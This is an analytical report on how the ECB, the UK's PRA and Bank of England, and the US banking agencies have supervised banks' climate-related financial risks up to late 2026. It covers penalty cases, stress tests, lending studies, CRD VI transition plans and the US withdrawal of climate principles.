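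European supervisors also use this approach outside climate risk. Ugena reported that 55% of the penalty proceedings the ECB and national authorities handled in 2024 concerned internal governance. CeFPro noted that some people in the industry and a few ECB officials considered the ECB's supervision too intrusive.

Supervisors still risk rewarding paperwork. Suppose one bank spends an extra 65 days checking the address of every house, while another submits a polished report on time that relies on regional averages. If supervisors check just the date and the headings, they will penalise only the careful bank. A bank that understands this will hire consultants to write the report without involving its loan officers.

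The two cases do not look quite that bad. ABANCA blamed an error in an existing report, and Crédit Agricole complained about the level of detail. Both replies suggest that the banks had submitted something and that the ECB had rejected its content, so supervisors would have had to read more than the headings. But the ECB did not publish which portfolios or risks were missing, so other banks could not learn what would have been good enough, and outsiders cannot judge whether the gaps mattered.

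Even a very good assessment does not oblige a bank to lend differently. Forests & Finance's *Crédit Agricole fined by the ECB* (2026), a statement by a campaign group, called identifying the risks "only the first step". It estimated that Crédit Agricole had provided more than $1 billion of credit between 2020 and 2025 to companies whose products are linked to deforestation. The ECB's order did not require the bank to reduce this lending. The ECB's task is to keep banks safe, so harm to forests would not by itself have justified such a requirement. The ECB could object if the bank had ignored the chance that new laws or lawsuits would stop those companies from repaying.

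Supervisors can give banks less reason to treat an assessment as paperwork by checking whether it affects their decisions, as they did with client files in 2022. The nine binding decisions after the second deadline came closer to this because they covered strategy and risk management. But the only penalty payments announced so far are for the assessment itself, the step furthest from lending decisions. To find out whether ABANCA's late assessment was worth enforcing, its supervisors would have to check whether the assessment has since changed the terms of any loan.

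## What had changed in banks and in the law by 2026

Supervisors do not publish what they find in a bank's loan files, so outsiders can't tell whether ABANCA lends differently now that it has finished its assessment. They can learn more about banks as a group, because the ECB has compared banks' practices in 2022 with those at the end of 2024, and economists have begun to study whether the ECB's climate supervision changed lending. Meanwhile, the EU wrote a duty to plan for climate risk into its banking law, and the ECB began to wind down the special programme it had started in 2020.

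### The ECB's before-and-after figures

Elderson published the comparison in July 2025. For both dates the ECB graded practices on the scale from the 2022 thematic review.

| Level of practice | 2022 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% |
| Basic | 54% | 17% |
| Emerging | 18% | 22% |
| Leading | 3% | 56% |

These are large changes for little more than two years. In 2022 only 21% had reached the emerging or leading level, so at least 35 of the 56 percentage points in the bottom row must have come from basic practices or none, a jump of two levels or more.

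The ECB applied the 2022 standard to both columns. If it had raised the standard as banks improved, much of the progress would have disappeared from the figures. But "leading" in the second column means about as good as the best banks were in 2022, and the ECB had published 26 good practices from that year for other banks to copy. The table also shows that 22% of banks still had only basic practices or none when the final deadline for meeting every expectation in the guide passed.

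The 2022 column is hard to reconcile with the ECB's statement that year that more than 85% of banks had at least basic practices in most areas. If 25% of banks had no practices, that share could not have exceeded 75%. The bottom row has a similar problem, because the ECB reported in 2022 that a quarter of banks had at least one leading practice, and the later figure is 3%.

Elderson did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the later percentages count practices, although he wrote of banks. Supervisors examined 30 areas in 2022, so 100 banks would have received 3,000 grades. If 25% of the grades were "none", the average bank would have had seven or eight gaps and could still have had basic practices in most areas. If 3% were "leading", 25 banks could have earned those 90 grades with three or four each. Both results fit the 2022 report. On this reading, the 56% means that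 banks had reached the leading level in a little over half of the areas on average, not that 56% of banks had reached it in every area. The ECB may instead have given each bank one overall grade under a stricter rule than it used in 2022.

The figures on material risk vary too, though less. Elderson wrote in July 2025 that more than 90% of banks considered themselves materially exposed to C&E risks, up from half in 2021. In a speech that October, he put the 2021 figure at 56%. The banks' self-assessments can explain part of the gap between the two 2021 figures, since half of the banks had expected a material effect within three to five years and another 8% only later. The increase is large with either figure. But nearly every bank now gives the same answer, so a supervisor learns little from it and has to look at which risks each bank has named and in which portfolios.

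### What the grades leave out

According to a note to the ECB's chart, a bank counts as having a leading practice even if it applies the practice to only some of its exposures. The mortgage lender in the ECB's 2022 example could therefore count as having a leading practice for its work on company loans, although it had no method for its mortgages.

The before-and-after figures update only the 2022 scores for the quality of banks' practices. Elderson published no new scores for whether banks carried out their policies, or for coverage, where supervisors had found blind spots at 96% of banks. The July article did report that three-quarters of banks still left some material risk drivers out of their ICAAPs.

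Elderson described other gaps without giving figures, and they resemble those of 2022. Banks often apply a sound practice to only some of the relevant loans, regions or types of risk. They have done more on credit risk than on operational or market risk. Some consider transition risk when they value property but ignore physical risk. For example, a bank with 1,000 coastal mortgages might collect an energy certificate for every house and never check which ones could flood. The certificates are useful because inefficient homes may lose value, but they contain no information about flooding, which is the danger the bank is most likely to face.

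By October 2025 all banks had defined key risk indicators, the measures they use to track climate risk. In 2021 only 5% had set a numerical limit on such an indicator. These two figures measure different things, because a bank can track an indicator without acting on it. Elderson reported that banks did not consistently link their indicators for real-estate lending to follow-up action.

Progress on nature-related risks, such as water shortages and the loss of species, started later. Almost 40% of banks had no formal approach to managing them in 2022, and by October 2025 only 7% lacked a clear strategy. About three-quarters used some quantitative method. Many banks, however, had yet to respond systematically to what they found in their materiality assessments.

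The ECB also graded the results of its own programme. Elderson presented the progress as evidence that the ECB's strategy had worked, and supervisors who had spent years asking banks for better documents had some reason to see an improvement. The fixed 2022 scale limited how far their standards could drift, and the ECB was still deciding on penalty payments when the figures appeared, so it did not spare every bank. An outside reviewer could test the grades more directly by scoring a sample of files from 2022 and 2024 without knowing which year each file came from.

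Even accurate grades would not show how much of the improvement was due to the ECB. In 2019, fewer than a quarter of banks had demonstrably considered climate and nature risks in their risk management, and over the following years other pressures besides the ECB pushed banks to do so. The Network for Greening the Financial System grew from 45 members in 2019 to 149 in 2025, so supervisors in many countries were raising the subject. Investors were also asking about it. Severe floods in Valencia in 2024 gave any bank with mortgages there its own reason to check flood maps. To isolate the ECB's influence, researchers need a comparison group of banks that the ECB pressed less hard.

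### Did climate supervision change lending?

Economists have looked for such a group and compared its lending with that of the banks under pressure, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that supervised banks cut their lending to steel and cement companies from €100 million to €90 million, while other banks cut theirs from €100 million to €96 million. The researcher assumes that the supervised banks would have cut €4 million anyway, as the other banks did, and attributes the remaining €6 million to supervision. This works only if lending by the two groups would have changed by the same amount without supervision.

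*Climate supervisory shocks and bank lending* (Aiello, 2024), a Bank of Italy working paper, studies how the ECB's attention to climate risk since 2020 affected the supply and price of credit in the short term. *Climate supervisory shocks and bank credit lending*, Aiello's presentation of the research, identifies two events that could have changed banks' behaviour: the publication of the guide in November 2020 and the announcement, a year later, of the 2022 stress test. The study counts every significant institution in the euro area as affected, so it has to compare them with banks the ECB does not supervise directly.

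Many small and unlisted companies do not publish their emissions, and in Italy such companies account for 47% of loans to firms. Aiello therefore estimated emissions company by company and matched the estimates to detailed supervisory data. The banks under direct ECB supervision shifted credit towards less polluting companies. The result held when Aiello took account of government-guaranteed loans from the Covid-19 pandemic, which might otherwise have distorted it.

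But the whole shift came from supervised banks that had made climate commitments, even though banks without such commitments had received the same guide and the same notice of a stress test. Aiello also found mixed evidence on whether banks treated heavily polluting borrowers differently when those borrowers had promised to cut their emissions. If that finding is right, it is a weakness in the banks' response. A carbon tax would hurt a steelmaker with no plans to replace its coal furnaces much more than one that is already replacing them, even if their emissions are the same today.

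*Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* used data on individual loans in the euro area to examine the 2022 stress test. Banks that took part significantly reduced their credit to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, relative to banks that did not. They did so even though the ECB had attached no capital requirement to the results and did not publish individual banks' scores. Among the affected companies, smaller borrowers lost more credit. When the study split the participants by their test results, only the best performers had made a significant reduction.

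In both studies, the banks that changed their lending were those already ahead. The ECB could take some comfort from this, because a bank cannot avoid or reprice a dangerous loan until it has identified it. Supervision would therefore probably affect lending first at banks with good information. The weaker banks might follow once they had built the same tools, and the binding decisions of 2023 and 2024 were intended to make them do so.

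The advanced banks may instead have been moving away from polluters for their own reasons. A bank that has promised its investors that it will cut the emissions it finances will lend less to coal companies whether or not the ECB writes to it. If such banks are more common among significant institutions than among small banks, the effect of their promises will look like an effect of ECB supervision. A better test would compare banks with similar commitments, some under direct ECB supervision and some not. The second group would be hard to find in the euro area, because the ECB directly supervises nearly all the large banks there.

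The timing also makes it harder to compare large and small banks. The guide appeared during the pandemic, and the stress test coincided with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a surge in energy prices. These shocks changed how much polluting companies wanted to borrow, and large and small banks lend to different companies. Comparing how different banks treat the same borrower reduces this problem but leaves out companies that borrow from only one kind of bank. Estimated emissions add more error, especially if they make two companies in the same industry look alike when one is much cleaner.

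"Significantly" is also a statistical term here. It means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, not that the reduction was large enough to make a bank safer. A bank with €100 billion of loans, including €20 billion to high-emission industries, could cut its high-emission lending by 2% and change only 0.4% of its loan book. A 20% cut would change 4% and could make the bank safer, but only if the bank dropped the riskiest loans and didn't replace them with worse ones.

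The ECB's stated aim was not to reduce lending to polluters. In July 2025 Elderson wrote that stress tests could help banks adapt without having to abandon industries they knew well. A bank can protect itself and keep lending to a borrower by asking for better collateral, shortening the loan or charging more for it. This makes the finding about smaller borrowers awkward. Small companies may be less able to survive a carbon tax, but they also supply less data, and a bank that cuts them off because it can't assess them has learned little about its risk.

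Neither study's main result concerns physical risk. If the bank with the coastal mortgages had started checking addresses in 2021 and stopped lending on the lowest streets, a comparison based on companies' emissions would not show it. Both studies measure what banks lent, and it will take years of repayments and defaults to find out whether the new loans were safer.

The research is new and comes largely from within central banking. Schreiner and Beyer described *The impact of ECB Banking Supervision on climate risk and sustainable finance* as a first empirical analysis of the ECB's effect on banks' climate exposures, risk management and green lending, and the ECB published it in its own working paper series. Aiello works at the Bank of Italy, which takes part in European banking supervision. These papers carry the usual statement that the views are the researchers' own, and central banks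 often have the only data detailed enough for such work. Given the present evidence, it is reasonable to believe that the ECB's attention had some effect on lending by the more advanced banks, but the evidence that it changed lending at the banks that most worried the ECB is much weaker.

### A legal duty to plan

While researchers were studying the effects of the ECB's non-binding guide, the EU changed the law behind it.

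| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2026 | Date for applying the new EU rules on banks' climate plans |
| 26 June 2026 | The ECB announces the results of its review of guidance |
| October 2026 | The ECB starts to review its old findings |
| 19 November 2026 | The ECB publishes its priorities for 2027–29 |
| 2027 | The ECB formally assesses banks' climate plans |

When the ECB wrote its guide in 2020, it had to derive a duty to manage climate risk from general articles of the Capital Requirements Directive. The revised directive, CRD VI, addresses this risk explicitly. Banks must prepare plans to address the C&E risks that arise as the economy adjusts to climate neutrality by 2050. Supervisors must check the plans and assess banks' progress. Guidelines from the EBA on managing environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks, which also apply from January 2026, explain in more detail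 what banks should do.

The plan concerns the bank's own safety, unlike a public promise to cut emissions. A bank with €1 billion of loans to coal and gas companies might identify in its plan which of these clients have a workable way to change their business, which loans it will not renew and how much it expects to have outstanding in 2030. The plan might also cover what the bank would do if a government brought in a carbon tax five years early. Supervisors could check each year whether the bank was keeping to the plan without having to agree with the bank on the eventual loss. They would still have to judge whether a target such as €600 million in 2030 was sensible, and a rough idea of the loss would help them do that.

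CRD VI makes it harder for banks to argue that the ECB turned guidance into law when it ordered them to carry out climate assessments. A bank that has no plan under the new rules is breaching a duty set by the EU's legislators. The change does not settle the cases of ABANCA and Crédit Agricole, whose delays occurred in 2024. A bank in their position might even argue that legislators would not have needed to add a climate duty if one already existed. The ECB could reply that banks already had a duty to assess every material risk, and that the new duty was to plan for the transition.

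CRD VI is a directive, so it applies to banks through national laws, and much still depends on what a supervisor considers an adequate plan. Crédit Agricole complained about the level of detail the ECB had demanded, and a similar dispute could still arise over a transition plan under CRD VI.

The ECB introduced the new requirement gradually. Elderson explained that the ECB already assessed most of what the EBA guidelines covered, so it would concentrate on the new elements. It planned informal talks with banks from the end of 2025 and throughout 2026, and a more formal assessment only in 2027. Yet in 2020, when the law was much less explicit, it had told banks that existing law left little room for a transition period. Banks had made progress since then, which is a fair reason for more patience, but the gaps in coverage suggest that some of the plans will have gaps as well.

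Banks also need information from their clients to write a good plan, and the EU has been reducing what it asks companies to report. In 2025 the European Commission proposed to limit its main sustainability reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees. The ECB recommended that companies with 500 to 1,000 employees also report, under simpler standards. Elderson warned that excluding too many companies could leave supervisors and banks without comparable data on important parts of the economy. A bank can ask a client directly for the location of its factories, but if every bank asks in its own way, the client has more work and the answers are harder to compare.

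### From a special programme to ordinary supervision

In October 2025 Elderson announced that the ECB was ready to move "from a foundational to a business-as-usual approach" to climate supervision. Joint Supervisory Teams would follow up the remaining problems bank by bank. Supervisors would consider climate risk in on-site inspections, checks on whether senior managers are suitable, reviews of the money banks set aside for bad loans, and stress-test scenarios.

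This fits the Basel Committee's view that climate change is a cause of ordinary banking risks. An inspector examining how a bank values its mortgages can ask for the flood map at the same time, and the bank doesn't have to explain its lending to two groups of supervisors. This approach may also move climate risk from a specialist department to the loan office, where the ECB had always wanted it.

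The ECB made its most useful discoveries in 2022 by putting the same questions to every bank. If each supervisory team follows up its own bank's problems, it may solve them without producing any figure that outsiders can compare with 2022. The ECB could avoid this by repeating the 2022 exercise every few years, including the scores for coverage and effectiveness. It does plan to compare banks again, but on their transition plans. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, the ECB's work programme for 2026–28 includes this thematic review and follow-up on shortcomings from the 2022 review and stress test.

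In the same speech, Elderson denied that the change meant a retreat and called stepping back "not an option". He cited scenarios in which extreme weather costs the euro area up to 5% of its economic output within five years. Donnery and Quagliariello (2026), in *Supervisory priorities 2026-28*, also wrote that climate disasters were becoming more frequent and that transition risks were rising as governments lost momentum towards net zero. But they expected the ECB to gradually shift effort from fixing old weaknesses and checking banks against its expectations towards supporting banks' transition planning.

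These positions are compatible if banks can now manage the growing risk with less prompting. The ECB's own evidence that they can is mixed, because a good practice that covers only part of a bank will not protect the rest. Much depends on how much time supervisory teams spend on the risk without a separate programme.

The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2025-27* (2024) stated that full compliance with its climate expectations would "remain a priority". Its *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* had two main themes, resilience to geopolitical and economic shocks and the resilience of banks' operations and technology. Climate had become one item among several, but it still had its own tasks. It came under the first theme, where the ECB called on banks to further strengthen their management of climate risk.

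The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on 19 November 2026 and announced them as a focus on banks' financial and operational resilience. Climate does not appear in that headline. It did not appear in the main themes for 2026–28 either, but it was in the work programme beneath them, so the headline alone does not show that the ECB had dropped the subject.

Several commitments from before the announcement also extend into 2027, including the formal assessment of transition plans. According to The Brussels Times' *ECB unveils new climate and banking strategies amid pivotal reforms*, the ECB intends to comply by 1 January 2027 with joint EU guidelines on including ESG risks in supervisory stress tests. ESG Today's *ECB to Intensify Monitoring of Physical Climate Risk Impact* reported that the ECB intended to do more work on transition plans and on banks' ability to deal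 with physical risk after its 2024–25 climate plan ended. These commitments make a complete withdrawal unlikely, though they do not show how many staff the ECB will assign to the work.

### What became of the 2020 guide

In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it had reviewed about 130 guides, reports, letters and methodologies. It discontinued around 40 as outdated, superseded or no longer relevant, but will keep them on its website with a label. It also named others that it had revised or planned to revise.

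The 2020 climate guide is not among the publications named for revision. The ECB did amend a "Guide on materiality assessment", but that amendment concerned a technical charge on derivatives, not climate. The climate guide was therefore either left unchanged or discontinued, and it is unclear which. The ECB may have kept it because it was still following up shortcomings it had used the guide to identify, and withdrawing the guide would have been inconvenient. But the EBA guidelines now cover much of the same ground, and the ECB was removing texts that newer ones had superseded, so it may have discontinued the guide.

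Whether the ECB has discontinued the guide matters less than it would have in 2021, when the guide was the only detailed account of what a bank had to do about climate risk. The duties the ECB relied on remain in the directive, so a bank still has to assess its material risks, and it now has to write a transition plan too. Without the guide, it would lose a convenient description of what its supervisors are likely to look for.

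How supervisors use such guides may matter more. Elderson (2026), in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, wrote that a bank's departure from a guide "should not, in itself, trigger supervisory reaction". A supervisor with a concern should discuss the underlying risk and whether the bank's arrangements are sound for its circumstances, and explain how the concern relates to the law. The ECB is training staff across the euro area to apply this approach consistently.

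This was already the position in principle in 2020, but in practice the ECB had graded banks against the guide's expectations and set a date for meeting all of them. A supervisor who follows Elderson's 2026 instruction has to do more than point to an expectation that a bank has missed.

That is a sensible discipline for a familiar risk. If a bank ignores a recommended limit on property lending but has few property loans and plenty of capital, the supervisor should probably leave it alone. Climate risk is harder, because a bank without a flood map can argue that its arrangements are sound, and the supervisor has no reliable loss estimate to answer with. Under the 2020 guide, the missing evidence was itself the shortcoming, so the supervisor did not need to have that argument.

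The supervisor can still reasonably answer that, without a map or something equivalent, the bank has no basis for judging a risk that the law requires it to assess. This argument relies on the law and the bank's circumstances, as Elderson wants, and the bank still has to justify its approach. It takes more work than checking the bank against a list, and a busy supervisor may decide not to pursue a small gap. Banks that have found a better method than the guide's will benefit, but some that haven't may benefit too.

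The ECB has pulled back further on governance and risk culture. It published a draft guide in July 2024, received over 1,000 comments and decided to replace it with a report on good practices, planned for early 2027. A bank need not follow a good practice if it has a suitable alternative. By contrast, the ECB kept its expectations on climate risk after consulting on the climate guide in 2020. It now seems less willing to press banks through detailed guidance, although on climate the new law partly makes up for this.

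### The review of old findings

The ECB is also asking banks to fix fewer problems. In supervisors' terms, a "finding" is a weakness they have identified and a "measure" is the action they ask the bank to take. Narring, Catarineu Rabell and colleagues (2026), in *Timely remediation for more resilient banks*, reported that about 12,000 measures were outstanding at the end of 2025, or roughly 100 per significant institution.

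Since 2025 banks have been able to close measures for low-severity findings themselves, without sending documents or waiting for a supervisor to check. The ECB closed 1,200 more measures than it created that year, and the total fell by another 600 in 2026. It then planned a one-off "refocusing exercise", starting in October 2026, to examine the rest. Supervisors would consider how severe and how old each finding was, how much it mattered to the bank's safety, how far the bank had got with fixing it, and whether they would probably need to intervene again. They could then simplify or stop their follow-up of the less important findings, but the bank would remain responsible for fixing the problem.

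Narring and colleagues do not mention climate or divide the 12,000 measures by subject. The 2022 thematic review alone found more than 25 shortcomings per bank, or at least 2,675 across the 107 large banks. If each had led to a separate measure that was still open, climate would account for more than a fifth of the 12,000. The real share is probably far lower, since banks had corrected many of the shortcomings by the end of 2024.

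A shorter list of open measures could make climate supervision more effective. A bank with 100 of them can easily spend its time on the simplest, and the ECB says it wants to escalate faster where a serious problem remains. The ECB announced ABANCA's payment 31 months after the general deadline for materiality assessments. With fewer minor points to follow up, supervisors might have dealt with that case sooner.

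The danger is that supervisors may misjudge which measures are minor. In the 2022 review, they read client files instead of relying on the banks' descriptions, and so discovered how little some policies affected lending. A bank that can close a measure by stating that it has complied no longer faces that check. This does little harm if the measure concerns the format of a report, but a region missing from a flood assessment may look just as minor and matter far more if the bank has many mortgages there.

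Climate findings from 2022 are now fairly old, and few banks have suffered losses that would show the findings were important. Both facts could count against the findings in the review. The ECB also considers whether a finding fits its supervisory priorities. This would have protected many of the climate findings under the 2026–28 programme, because it included follow-up on the 2022 shortcomings.

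Suppose the coastal bank still has an open measure from 2022 requiring it to match its mortgages to a flood map. Its supervisors could rate the finding minor because the bank has never lost money to a flood, or severe because the finding covers most of the bank's lending. They can settle the rating by asking for the addresses of the 1,000 houses and doing a rough check themselves, which would probably take less time than arguing about it.

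## Climate risk supervision in Britain and the United States

A British supervisor would have asked the bank with the coastal mortgages about its climate risks more than a year before the ECB did, but would have been less likely to penalise a poor answer. American supervisors wrote climate principles only for banks with over $100 billion in assets, so they would not have applied them to this bank. They withdrew the principles after two years.

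### Britain's 2019 statement

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. After reviewing both industries, the PRA (2019) found that few firms considered how their present actions would affect their future financial risks. On 15 April 2019 it published its expectations in SS3/19, *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing the financial risks* (2019), which covered British banks, building societies and insurers of every size.

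The PRA expected each board to understand the financial risks from climate change and oversee them within the firm's strategy and risk appetite, according to extracts in *UK* (2019), a post on the law blog Corporate Law and Governance. The law firm Shearman & Sterling (2019) noted in *UK Prudential Regulator Publishes Statements on Managing Climate Change Risks* that firms had until October to draw up a first plan and update the official form on senior managers' responsibilities. British rules make senior managers personally answerable to the regulator for the areas assigned to them. A senior manager at the coastal bank would therefore have had a personal reason to ask whether anyone had checked the houses against a flood map.

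The PRA followed up with a letter to chief executives in July 2020. It expected firms to make climate risk part of their ordinary risk management and find out how vulnerable their clients were, according to Clyde & Co's *Banks and insurers have more work to do on climate* (2022).

After that, the PRA relied mainly on further letters, individual feedback and talks with firms. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had fined any firm for managing climate risk badly, or set a daily penalty for delay as the ECB did.

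### The Bank of England's scenario exercise

In June 2021 the Bank of England launched a climate exercise for the largest insurers and seven large banks and building societies, including Barclays, HSBC and Nationwide. The seven lenders accounted for about 70% of bank lending to British households and businesses. The exercise used three scenarios, each covering 30 years. The Bank published *Results of the 2021 Climate Biennial Exploratory Scenario (CBES)* (2022) two months before the ECB's stress test results came out.

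| Scenario | What governments do | Carbon price in 2050, per tonne | Warming by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early action | Tighten policy gradually from the start | Just under $900 | 1.8°C |
| Late action | Wait ten years, then act abruptly | Over $1,000 | 1.8°C |
| No additional action | Adopt no new policies | About $30, as in 2020 | 3.3°C |

The Bank of England made the third scenario deliberately severe. It brought forward damage that scientists would expect between 2050 and 2080, and chose a temperature path near the top of the range for a world without new policies.

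Banks projected their highest losses under late action, where loss rates more than doubled. They projected about £110 billion of extra losses over the 30 years, roughly 30% more than under early action. About 40% of that fell in the first five years after governments acted, or nearly £9 billion a year across the seven banks. The Bank of England judged that banks and insurers could bear the costs of a transition without a large effect on their capital, although climate losses would reduce annual profits by 10–15% on average.

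The late action scenario included a recession, which none of the ECB's scenarios did, with unemployment at 8.5% and falling house prices. Banks have long records of what recessions do to mortgages, so they could model these losses fairly well. But the Bank of England chose how deep the recession would be, and a milder one would have produced a smaller total. Banks also had to assume that they kept their 2020 loans for all 30 years, which probably raised the total. Leaving trading losses out of the exercise lowered it.

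For companies that borrowed from more than one of the banks, the most cautious bank's estimated loss rate was on average about ten times that of the least cautious. If two banks had each lent £100 million to the same steelmaker, one might have expected to lose £1 million and the other £10 million. Some of the difference was legitimate, because one bank's loan may have been better secured than another's. But the banks also disagreed about whether companies would carry out their plans to cut emissions. Across all company lending, the highest estimates were only about twice the lowest, so a bank's total could look reasonable even when its estimates for individual borrowers were far from those of other banks.

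Bank of England staff estimated that correcting gaps in the banks' models of physical risk could raise losses on company loans by 40% in the third scenario, which would bring total losses close to those under late action. Insurers that could adjust models bought from outside providers to fit the scenario projected significantly higher losses than those that could not. Staff estimated that the true increase in British insurance losses could be up to four times the increase insurers had submitted.

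This is better evidence of underestimation than the ECB had in 2022, because it compares stronger and weaker models of the same events. But it covers only the losses in a scenario that the Bank of England deliberately made severe, not how likely that scenario is.

The Bank of England used the results to check firms' progress against SS3/19 and ruled out using them to set capital requirements. Much like the ECB, it found that banks had assigned responsibilities and set up committees, but few had numerical measures of how much climate risk they would accept.

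### What the PRA changed in 2025

In 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) still considered progress "uneven", and firms had asked for more detail. The PRA drafted a new statement, and 59 respondents commented on it. The final version took effect on 3 December 2025 and replaced SS3/19. The PRA's reply to the comments, *Enhancing banks’ and insurers’ approaches to managing climate-related risks* (2025), calls the new statement SS4/25, but the PRA later renumbered it SS5/25.

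The PRA now expects banks to include climate risk in their ICAAPs and to show how scenario analysis informs their decisions. In *Climate risk under the clock*, the law firm Slaughter and May says reverse stress tests are likely to be useful for firms with material climate risks. The ECB used the same method for geopolitical risk in 2026.

After the consultation, the PRA relaxed some of its proposals on measurement:

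| Subject | Draft | Final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in data | Quantify it | Understand it |
| Missing data | Use conservative proxies | Use appropriate proxies and know their limits |
| Distant scenarios | Less explicit about precision | Rely more on narrative than on exact numbers |

The change on distant scenarios is sensible, given that seven large banks could produce estimates for the same customer that differed tenfold. The change on proxies, however, weakens a bank's incentive to fill gaps in its data. Suppose the coastal bank does not know where 200 of its 1,000 mortgaged houses are. It would have a good reason to look up the addresses if it had to assume that all 200 could flood, but if it can apply the regional average, looking them up may only reveal that more of the houses are at risk than the average implied.

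The PRA gave firms six months to compare their practices with the new statement and plan how to close the gaps, so from June 2026 supervisors could ask for the results. Unlike the ECB, it set no common date for closing them. The PRA has not published grades that would show whether British banks did worse without final deadlines and binding decisions.

### The American pilot and principles

Three federal agencies share most bank supervision in the United States: the Federal Reserve (the central bank, or Fed), the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury. The Fed joined the Network for Greening the Financial System in 2020 (Schroeder, *Federal Reserve withdraws from global regulatory climate change group*). In 2023 it ran a pilot exercise on climate risk with Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan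 Chase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo.

The Federal Reserve's *Pilot Climate Scenario Analysis Exercise* (2024) had two parts. For physical risk, the banks estimated how a severe event would affect their property loans over one year. Some ran simulations of thousands of hurricanes, while others designed a storm to hit the places where they had lent most. Each bank also chose a second hazard, and estimated the effects with existing insurance and with none. For transition risk, the banks looked at the ten years to 2032 and compared current policies with a path to net-zero emissions by 2050.

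The Fed asked banks to estimate changes in the probability of default and loss given default, and did not make its own estimates to check theirs. Like the Bank of England, it told banks to assume their loans stayed the same and attached no capital requirement to the results.

The six banks had far larger budgets than the coastal lender but ran into the same problems. They lacked consistent data on buildings, insurance cover and clients' plans. Most fed climate-adjusted inputs into their existing credit models, which assumes that past relationships will still hold in a changed climate. Many bought models from outside firms that kept the workings secret, so they struggled to check them. The banks told the Fed that the uncertainty made it hard to decide how to include climate risk in everyday risk management.

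The agencies had meanwhile been drafting guidance, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue principles for climate-related financial risk management for large financial institutions* (2023) announced the final version on 24 October 2023. The Federal Register's *Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions* (2023) covers much of the same ground as the ECB's guide, including boards, lending limits, data and scenario analysis. The agencies asked banks to include material climate risks in their risk management, but stated that the principles did not have the force of law and set no specific requirements. They also rejected requests to promote a low-carbon economy, because their mandate was the safety and soundness of banks.

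### How the agencies withdrew

| Date | Decision | Reason the agency gave |
|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | The Fed leaves the Network for Greening the Financial System | The network's work had spread beyond the Fed's statutory mandate |
| 31 March 2025 | The OCC leaves the principles | They were burdensome and duplicated existing guidance |
| 16 October 2025 | All three agencies withdraw the principles | Existing standards were enough, and the principles could distract from other risks |

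The Federal Reserve (2025) announced its exit from the network three days before President Trump's inauguration. Yung reported in *Federal Reserve Withdraws From Climate Consortium* that the governors voted 5–0, with two abstaining. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC followed within days and the OCC in February.

When the OCC (2025) abandoned the principles, its acting head argued that existing guidance already covered severe weather and natural disasters. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce withdrawal of principles for climate-related financial risk management* (2025) gave a similar reason for the joint decision that October. In the formal notice, the Federal Reserve's *Rescission of Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management for Large Financial Institutions*, the agencies cited a section of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act that requires them to set safety standards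 for banks, and added that banks of all sizes should still address every material risk, including emerging ones.

The ECB had started from nearly the same premise in 2020 but concluded that it could tell banks what existing law required of them, while the American agencies concluded that banks did not need to be told. The American conclusion is safe only if banks would look for the risk without prompting, and most European banks had not done so before the ECB pressed them.

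### Is climate risk part of a supervisor's job?

Fed Governor Christopher Waller had opposed the principles from the start. In his Madrid speech *Climate Change and Financial Stability*, Waller (2023) accepted that climate change was real but denied that it seriously threatened large American banks or the financial system. He argued that a risk can threaten the system only if it takes effect fairly soon and causes losses large enough to harm the wider economy. Because supervisors cannot prepare for every possible shock separately, he argued, they should make sure that banks have enough capital and cash for shocks in general.

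To support this, Waller cited the Fed's 2022 stress test, which assumed that property prices would fall by more than 25% nationwide, as the Fed's tests typically do. The largest banks were projected to lose $612 billion, including about $99 billion on loans secured on property. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.4% to 9.7%, still more than double the minimum. Waller also cited research by Blickle, Hamerling and Morgan, who found that past disasters had little or no effect on the performance of American banks. Detroit had lost two-thirds of its population and much of its property value over several decades without endangering the financial system, and Waller asked why a slow decline of coastal cities would be different.

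This argument is strong for large banks with loans all over the country, but much weaker for a local lender. Using the same houses and sale costs as before, a 25% fall in prices would cost the coastal bank €68,750 on each defaulted mortgage, while the 45% fall that the ECB assumed for high-risk flood areas would cost it €103,750. A national test can therefore be harsher than a flood for JPMorgan but milder than a flood for a bank with all its mortgages in one town. The American agencies acknowledged that smaller banks could have material climate risks, but applied the principles only to large banks, for which Waller's objection was most convincing.

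Waller thought a more serious danger was that insurers might leave a region all at once and cause property prices to collapse. The reply was that people were already adapting, since investors had priced heat stress into bonds from about 2013 and banks had reduced lending in areas more affected by climate change. Loans and other assets at American banks also reprice about every four years on average, which gives banks time to charge more. But a bank can only reprice a flood risk it knows about, and the six banks in the Fed's pilot lacked basic data on buildings and insurance.

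Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision by 2025, was more concerned with the guidance itself. In *Statement on the Rescission of the Principles for Climate-Related Financial Risk Management* (2025), she compared the guidance's open-ended time horizon with the two years covered by the Fed's capital stress test and the 30 days covered by one of its liquidity rules. She argued that predictions about the distant future depend so heavily on assumptions that they do little to help a bank manage risk.

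The British and European exercises largely support this criticism of long-term loss estimates, but it does not apply to mapping flood risk for existing mortgages. The PRA continued to address climate risk and dealt with part of the problem by letting banks use their usual horizon in the ICAAP and describe the distant future mainly in words.

Bowman also warned that banks might stop lending to certain industries, or to poorer communities in exposed areas. There is some evidence for this in the Bank of England's third scenario, where banks planned to lend less against homes at high physical risk, and about 7% of the households that insurers covered could have lost their insurance. Floods would cause much of that harm, and a bank that ignored the risk would only delay it. But if a bank stops lending to a whole district without checking individual houses, families on the higher streets lose credit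 for no good reason.

The deeper dispute is over the Fed's mandate. Bowman feared that supervisors, who do most of their work in private, could use "financial risk" as a pretext for climate policy. The ECB replies to such critics that ignoring a material driver of risk would itself be political. Supervisors should examine anything that can cause a bank losses, including climate change, even when it is politically contested.

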